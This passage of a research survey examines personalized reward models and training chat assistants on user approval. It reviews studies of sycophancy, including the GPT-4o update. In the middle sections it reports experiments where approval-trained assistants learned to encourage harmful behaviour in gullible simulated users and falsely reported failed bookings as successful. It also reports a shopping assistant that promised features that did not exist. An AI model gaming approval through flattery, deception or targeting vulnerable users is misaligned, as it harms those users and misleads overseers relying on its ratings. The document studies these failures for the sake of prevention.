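Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, predict a new rater's next choice without fitting anything for her. They give some of her past choices as input to a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, which makes the prediction.

But they prove that a single-layer version can remain wrong about some people however many choices it is given. This version averages the differences between chosen and rejected responses and applies a fixed linear formula to the result. Suppose the two responses always differ by one unit of detail. A rater who values that unit at 1 picks the more detailed response 73% of the time, which gives an average of 0.46. A rater who values it at 4 picks the more detailed response 98% of the time, which gives 0.96. The second rater's preference is four times as strong, but her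 average is only about twice as large. A linear formula that was right for the first rater would predict that the second picks the more detailed response 89% of the time instead of 98%. When several features matter, this compression of strong preferences can reverse the predicted trade-off between them.

The paper concludes that choices between two responses are not enough for this kind of adaptation, even with a more expressive network. This goes further than the proof, which covers only the single-layer version. With enough varied comparisons and known features, ordinary logistic regression would recover the rater's weights in this model. As a remedy, the researchers add the time a rater takes to choose, because quick decisions tend to indicate strong preferences.

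### How predictable individuals are

The benefit of a personal reward model depends on how much people disagree, and its quality is limited by how consistent each person is. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures disagreement by how often a majority vote matches each rater's own choice. It calls someone a minority user if the vote matches their choice less than half the time.

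In the Reddit summary data, the vote matched the choices of each of the five most active raters 81–87% of the time, so none of them was a minority user. The clearest minority users were in a simulated dataset, where the vote matched some users' choices only 33% of the time. Simulated populations can therefore exaggerate how much people benefit from personal rewards. People may also disagree unusually little about summaries. Measuring how often people disagree about the same responses requires several raters per prompt. PRISM has only one, but Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset has several.

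*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on 2,830 questions. Each question comes from a different user and has a list of what that user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that followed the list and one that avoided it. The highest score any reward model achieved in any of the three subject areas was 75.94%. Raj cites this figure as evidence that a single reward model serves individuals poorly.

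But Ma and colleagues gave the reward models no information about the user in this test, so the figure measures how often a general idea of quality leads to the response that suits a particular person. It may be too high, because human raters also scored the rejected responses somewhat lower for helpfulness and accuracy. Gemini-3-Flash also got the best result on responses it had written itself.

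Adding a user's past questions directly to the input made the reward models less accurate. Using a separate model to predict the user's list from those questions usually reversed the decline, and often raised accuracy above its original level. When the reward models were given the true list, they were nearly perfect. The main difficulty is therefore working out what a person wants, rather than recognizing a response that provides it.

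### Counting losers after training

Predicting people's choices between existing responses is easier than finding out who is worse off under a trained policy, because the policy generates new responses. Bose and colleagues point out that the people in an existing dataset are no longer available to judge those new responses. Researchers usually use a language model as the judge instead, and its judgments may favor the majority's preferences.

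Ma and colleagues trained small policies on different reward models, had a language model score the answers against each user's list, and ranked the reward models by those scores. This ranking agreed only loosely with the one from their benchmark, with a correlation of 0.37 across six models. *P-GenRM* (2026) trained a policy on a personalized reward and reported average ratings from three language models. None of the experiments in this section reports a losing share, and one can be calculated only from the win rates that Chakraborty and colleagues report.

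A developer could use personal reward models to estimate the losing share, but their errors would matter. Suppose a change makes 20% of users worse off, and the models correctly predict whether each user prefers the new response 71% of the time, with errors equally likely for winners and losers. The estimated losing share is

0.20 × 0.71 + 0.80 × 0.29 = 0.37

which is nearly twice the true value. If nobody lost, the estimate would still be 29%. A developer who knew the error rate could correct the total, but not say which users had lost. Averaging over many prompts would reduce random errors, but it would not remove a consistent misunderstanding of what someone wants. Auditing the new policy with identifiable users would avoid relying on these predictions.

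### Personal policies and a choice of policies

If people want different things and don't have to share an answer, each can have their own policy. In the two-basis example, the assistant could give long responses to the three raters who prefer them and short ones to the other two. Training a full language model for every user would be impractical. Bose and colleagues describe a less compute-intensive approach from earlier work, which trains one language model for each basis reward and combines the models according to the user's weights.

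Even an accurate personal reward doesn't guarantee a good policy. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained simulated robots for scripted users who wanted different speeds, heights or levels of energy use. Some users' rewards were much harder to optimize from the initial policy, so the resulting policies served those users badly. Kim and Choi's method starts training from policies trained for other users, then gives each user the saved policy that their own reward model scores highest. With 12 users, it raised average satisfaction on one task to 0.51, from 0.34 when each user's policy was trained separately. Average training time fell from 2.6 to 1.1 hours. The results may not carry over to language models.

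Personalization can also damage abilities that everyone needs. Dong, Hu and colleagues found that personalized reward models could score up to 20% lower on tests of safety and reasoning. Zhang and colleagues don't recommend adapting an assistant to every preference, and say personalization needs bounds. Someone would have to set those bounds, and some users would then get an assistant that is worse by their own standards.

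Privacy is another problem. The college-advice company could infer students' interest in financial aid from their choices instead of asking about their income, but the inferred weights would reveal much the same information. Students might reasonably object to either method.

Offering a small number of policies reduces these problems. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) groups users by their preferences and trains one policy for each group. A company could also describe the policies and let people choose, without storing a preference profile. Letting people choose works well for length or style, which users can easily judge. It works less well for the Pell Grant, because a student who has never heard of the grant may not know which assistant would help her. People whose preferences fall between the available policies may also find that none suits them.

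### Decisions that everyone must share

Separate policies can't settle a decision that applies to everyone, such as whether a forum removes a post. Freedman proposes having a jury of personal reward models vote on possible responses. The vote leaves a record of how each juror's model ranked the options, though it doesn't prevent losses. She also suggests that a varied jury would be harder to exploit than a single reward, but her experiments don't test this.

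The experiments used simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with invented weights on six moral values, such as care, equality and loyalty. Freedman estimated each person's weights from comparisons and had juries of 30 vote under four rules. In seven of the nine cases where all the jurors came from the same century, the rules usually chose the same response. When the jury came equally from all three centuries, the rules agreed on only one of three questions.

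For a question about gender equality, two rules usually picked the 16th-century jury's favorite, while the other two, including Borda count, usually picked the 20th-century jury's. A question about marriage split the rules in the same way. The results show that a developer who knows everyone's rewards may still decide who loses by choosing how to count the votes. The voters were invented and answered a few questions, so the results don't measure how often the choice of rule would matter in practice.

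Freedman's system adapts to changing values by fitting weights for new people while leaving the basis rewards fixed. This takes much less work than starting again, but the original data limit what the system can learn. If the first raters all felt the same way about something, there might be no separate basis reward for it. People who later disagreed would then seem indifferent to it, and the system would not count their losses.

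## Approval from users of a chat assistant: gains on average, harm to some

Developers can also collect judgments from an assistant's own users, who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This feedback costs almost nothing, and users don't have to guess what someone else wanted. But they usually judge a response before they experience its consequences. The hidden context now includes users' beliefs, their circumstances and how easily others influence them. Users reveal some of this in what they write, so training can teach the assistant to respond to it.

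### Simulated users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of training a model to maximize this kind of approval. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, now outdated model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as gambling or drinking. In others, users wanted a booking that the assistant's software failed to make, asked whether to try something harmful, or raised political questions.

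The model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the assistant on both, and collected new conversations with the updated assistant. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. When every simulated user gave exploitable feedback, harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The assistant encouraged theft and drug use, and told users that failed bookings had succeeded.

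Real therapy users would not all reward such advice, so the researchers next split the users into two groups. "Gameable" users rewarded encouragement of their harmful plans, and their profiles, which the assistant could read, implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users' profiles described independent people. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

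The assistant learned to target gameable users even when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. In further tests with equal numbers of gameable and other users, it did so when the only clue was that the gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. When both groups opened with identical messages, the assistant had to tell them apart during the conversation and often failed. In that test, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

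Training barely changed the assistant's scores on standard benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good judgment). When 2% of users were gameable, the trained assistant scored the same as the original. Mixing safety examples into the training improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful therapy replies. When the researchers used another model to screen out harmful conversations, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but started talking users out of booking.

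The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad advice, so the experiment can't show how many real users would do so. But a developer might miss such a group. Suppose 98% of users approve of 80% of replies both before and after training, while approval among the other 2% rises from 40% to 90% because the assistant now encourages their gambling. Overall approval rises from 79.2% to 80.2%, and the losing share measured by approval is zero because neither group's approval falls.

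### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that the update had combined several changes, including fresher data and different handling of memory and user feedback. The update had also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

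Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its release evaluations measured it. The company released the model because of the favorable results, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

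OpenAI has direct knowledge of these events, but its account of the cause is partly conjecture. Its "early assessment" was that changes that each looked beneficial alone may have combined to produce sycophancy. It believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the new thumbs signal, which would have tested the explanation directly.

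The posts also don't identify which users liked the update or which it harmed, so no one can use them to calculate the share of users it left worse off. Average approval in a trial could rise because most people got better answers, because some people got more flattery, or for both reasons.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and block a launch over behavior problems even if user trials looked good. It also planned to rely more on hands-on testing, offer an early trial to users who wanted to give feedback, and weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

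### How preference training amplifies agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a general explanation that covers paid raters as well as users. It defines sycophancy narrowly, as agreement with a false belief the user has expressed or implied.

Suppose the reference policy agrees with a false belief with probability p and otherwise corrects it. Training with a KL penalty of τ reweights responses by exp(reward/τ), as in the Pell Grant example, which gives

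change in agreement rate = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(reward/τ) over the agreeing responses, m₀ is the same average over the corrections, and Z is the average over all responses. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

If every agreeing response scores 0.5 higher than every correction, a policy that initially agrees 30% of the time will agree 41% of the time after training at τ = 1 and 76% at τ = 0.25. One that starts at 1% reaches only 7% at τ = 0.25. Training therefore has the largest effect where the model already gave both kinds of response fairly often.

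When training is light, only the average rewards of corrections and agreeing responses matter, but under strong training a few very high-scoring responses can reverse the result. Suppose every correction has a reward of 1, while 90% of agreeing responses have a reward of 0 and the other 10% have a reward of 3. Corrections average 1 and agreeing responses average 0.3, so light training (τ = 2) lowers agreement from 30% to 26%. Stronger training (τ = 0.5) raises it to 71%, because it heavily favors the few agreeing responses with a reward of 3. A developer who tested only the lightly trained version would wrongly expect stronger training to reduce agreement.

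The reward gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, the difference in average reward equals the log-odds that raters choose agreement, averaged over the pairs. Its sign can differ from the majority's preference. If raters choose agreement 60% of the time on nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time on the tenth, agreement wins 54% of the comparisons overall. The average log-odds are nevertheless −0.09, because the odds against agreement on the tenth pair are 99 to 1.

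Pooled choices from raters who disagree often don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, which weakens the guarantee. Suppose the model's predicted rates are off by an average of 14 percentage points, as in the earlier example where B outscored the majority's favorite, and all observed and predicted rates lie between 10% and 90%. The paper's bound then guarantees a reward gap in favor of agreement only if the average log-odds of raters choosing agreement exceed 1.56, which corresponds to a rate of about 83%.

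Raters might favor agreement with a user's false belief because it seems kinder, or because they hold the same belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. They haven't tested this, but it would apply to every thumbs-up from a user. It would also apply more to Bai and colleagues' raters, who judged their own conversations, than to Ouyang and colleagues' contractors, who mostly judged responses to other people's prompts.

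To see how often reward models favor agreement, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger set made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. So preference training doesn't push every answer toward agreement, though a fully trained model in the study was more sycophantic overall than the version before reward training.

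The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief:

penalty = τ × log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

In the first example the penalty is 0.5, which exactly cancels the advantage of agreeing and returns the agreement rate to 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that don't raise the agreement rate, the one trained with the penalty is closest to the policy that ordinary training would produce. But the penalty doesn't correct sycophancy already present in the reference policy, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement and to know that the belief is false. The researchers did not train a model with the penalty, and they leave open how much of the ordinary benefit of training it would preserve.

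This remedy works much better for factual mistakes than for personal advice. Someone who is angry with a friend and asks for support in ending the friendship may not have said anything false.

### Measurements on later models

Recent models do well on simple tests of sycophancy. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested recent models with several kinds of probe, such as false premises and pushback, and found no sycophancy in 22 of 24 combinations of model, probe and prompting method. The paper concludes that the probes have become too easy. On a harder test built from personal disputes, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the writer's framing in five of ten cases where other people had judged the writer to be in the wrong, though ten cases is a very small sample.

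Models differ widely in how sycophantic they are. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) found that 17 models reversed their stance on a topic at rates from 5.3% for Gemini-3-Flash to 55.7% for Mistral-7B. More capable models reversed less often, whereas several earlier studies had found that sycophancy grew with model size. But progress has not been steady. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score for three generations of Gemini models rose from 1.43 to 1.83, then fell to 1.48. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own automated audit gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 1.77 and its successor, Opus 5.5, an average of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better.

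None of these figures isolates the effect of training models on user approval, and all of them describe the models' replies rather than what happened to users. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) measured how consulting a chatbot affected people's choices. Its 1,500 participants faced decisions such as how to invest or how much to give away. They first said which way they were leaning, then either consulted a chatbot or didn't. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it, but talking to it still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. A version instructed to be more sycophantic moderated choices less, but it didn't push people further apart than having no chatbot.

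Participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. This seems to contradict *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). In that study, people who discussed a personal conflict rated a sycophantic model higher for quality and trust than a non-sycophantic one, and were more willing to use it again. They also became less willing to repair the conflict. Both results could be true if people like some validation but not too much, since Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with an extremely sycophantic one. The subject probably matters too, since people have more reason to want support in a quarrel than in an investment task.

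The moderating effect is an average over participants and tasks, and one of the 30 tasks showed the opposite effect. The average is good evidence against the claim that sycophantic advice generally distorts decisions, but a group as small as 2% of participants could do much worse without noticeably changing it.

### When approval is itself a proxy

Treating each rater's reward function as a candidate true reward has a weakness when the reward is based on user approval, because a user may approve of a response that harms her. Her recorded reward is then a proxy for something else, and the assistant can learn to hack it even if she is its only user.

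Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *RLHS* with a simulated shopping assistant. A customer who bought nothing got a utility of 0, and one who bought a product that lacked a required feature got −1. A suitable purchase was worth up to 1, depending on whether a cheaper suitable product was available. If a customer needed an 8K television and the shop had none, an honest assistant would leave her with a utility of 0, while one that falsely promised 8K would please her at first but leave her with −1. When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B on ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while average utility fell below zero.

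In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for replies that could distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments for her or lead her to act against her values. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems got more thumbs-up than average. Some users who sent messages the assistant had written later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The study mostly measured the potential for harm, and people who rate conversations may not be typical, so it doesn't establish how often approval and harm coincide.

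Asking the same user twice wouldn't reveal the problem, because someone who wants encouragement to gamble may want it again tomorrow. A personal reward model would only predict that user's approval more accurately, and a policy trained on it could treat the user the way Williams and colleagues' assistant treated its gameable users. The change also passes every test for reward hacking if approval is the standard, because no user's recorded reward has fallen.

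Unlike a rater who lacks a fact, this user may know that gambling is ruining her. The response can also change the beliefs she uses to judge it, as when a response falsely promises an 8K television.

Checking whether the assistant expresses a variety of views wouldn't help either. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, point out that an assistant that agrees with everyone will express as many views as its users do. Its responses look diverse as a whole, although each user hears only her own opinion.

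### Standards other than immediate approval

One of the simulated users in Williams and colleagues' study was a 49-year-old manager who had often tried to quit smoking. He had just learned that he had high blood pressure, and asked whether it was too late to stop. If he gives a thumbs-up to a reply that tells him to keep smoking because it helps him at work, one could argue in at least three ways that he is worse off.

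The simplest option is to apply an outside standard of welfare, such as medical advice. This doesn't depend on the user's mood or on what the assistant has led him to believe, and a developer can apply it before anyone gets hurt. The agreement penalty is one such standard, limited to false beliefs. But an outside standard takes away the user's authority over his own good. Sharma and colleagues warn that an assistant that substitutes its own values for a user's can disempower him, even with good intentions. Vishwarupe and colleagues likewise ask who decides which changes of position count as principled. An outside standard for health may be uncontroversial, but one for religion, politics or relationships could count a minority's settled preferences as errors.

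A second way is to ask him later, so that he is still the judge but can take the consequences into account. But later feedback is slow, and it is hard to trace a change in someone's life to one reply. Some people will have stopped using the assistant, and others will never discover what went wrong, such as a low-income student who never hears of the Pell Grant and so doesn't know he missed it.

Liang and colleagues avoid the wait by having a language model simulate the outcome, which the evaluator sees before giving a rating. The simulation can be imperfect, but it must be independent of what the assistant told the user, so that a false promise can't improve the predicted outcome. In their shopping test, training this way raised both satisfaction and utility, and it also did better than ordinary feedback in a study with human participants. However, predicting how someone will feel years after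 a divorce is much harder than checking a shop's records to see whether a television has 8K resolution.

Collecting ratings after a short delay can also make things worse. In Williams and colleagues' tests of advice about harmful activities, users who followed bad advice had a pleasant experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation, so training taught the assistant to encourage them. Ratings collected after a longer delay would reflect more of the harm, but they would also reward an assistant for gradually changing what users want until they were satisfied with the result.

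The third way is to ask what he would endorse after careful thought, with the relevant facts and away from the pressure of the moment. Sharma and colleagues use a similar standard. They judge an interaction by a person's deeper and more lasting values instead of a passing preference, and they don't treat relying on an assistant as harmful in itself. Someone who wants comfort tonight and advice tomorrow may be making a reasonable choice.

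Considered judgment is the most natural fix for the idea of raters as true rewards, because the reward still belongs to the person. But it loses the main advantage of approval data, which developers can record cheaply and at scale. Somebody also has to decide which facts users should consider and how long they should think, and an assistant that guides their reflection could influence their answers. Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for harm because conversations often don't show what users value or what they do next.

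Sometimes they do show it. The smoker had described his repeated attempts to quit, so a developer could count the encouragement to smoke as a setback to that goal, however the smoker rated the response.
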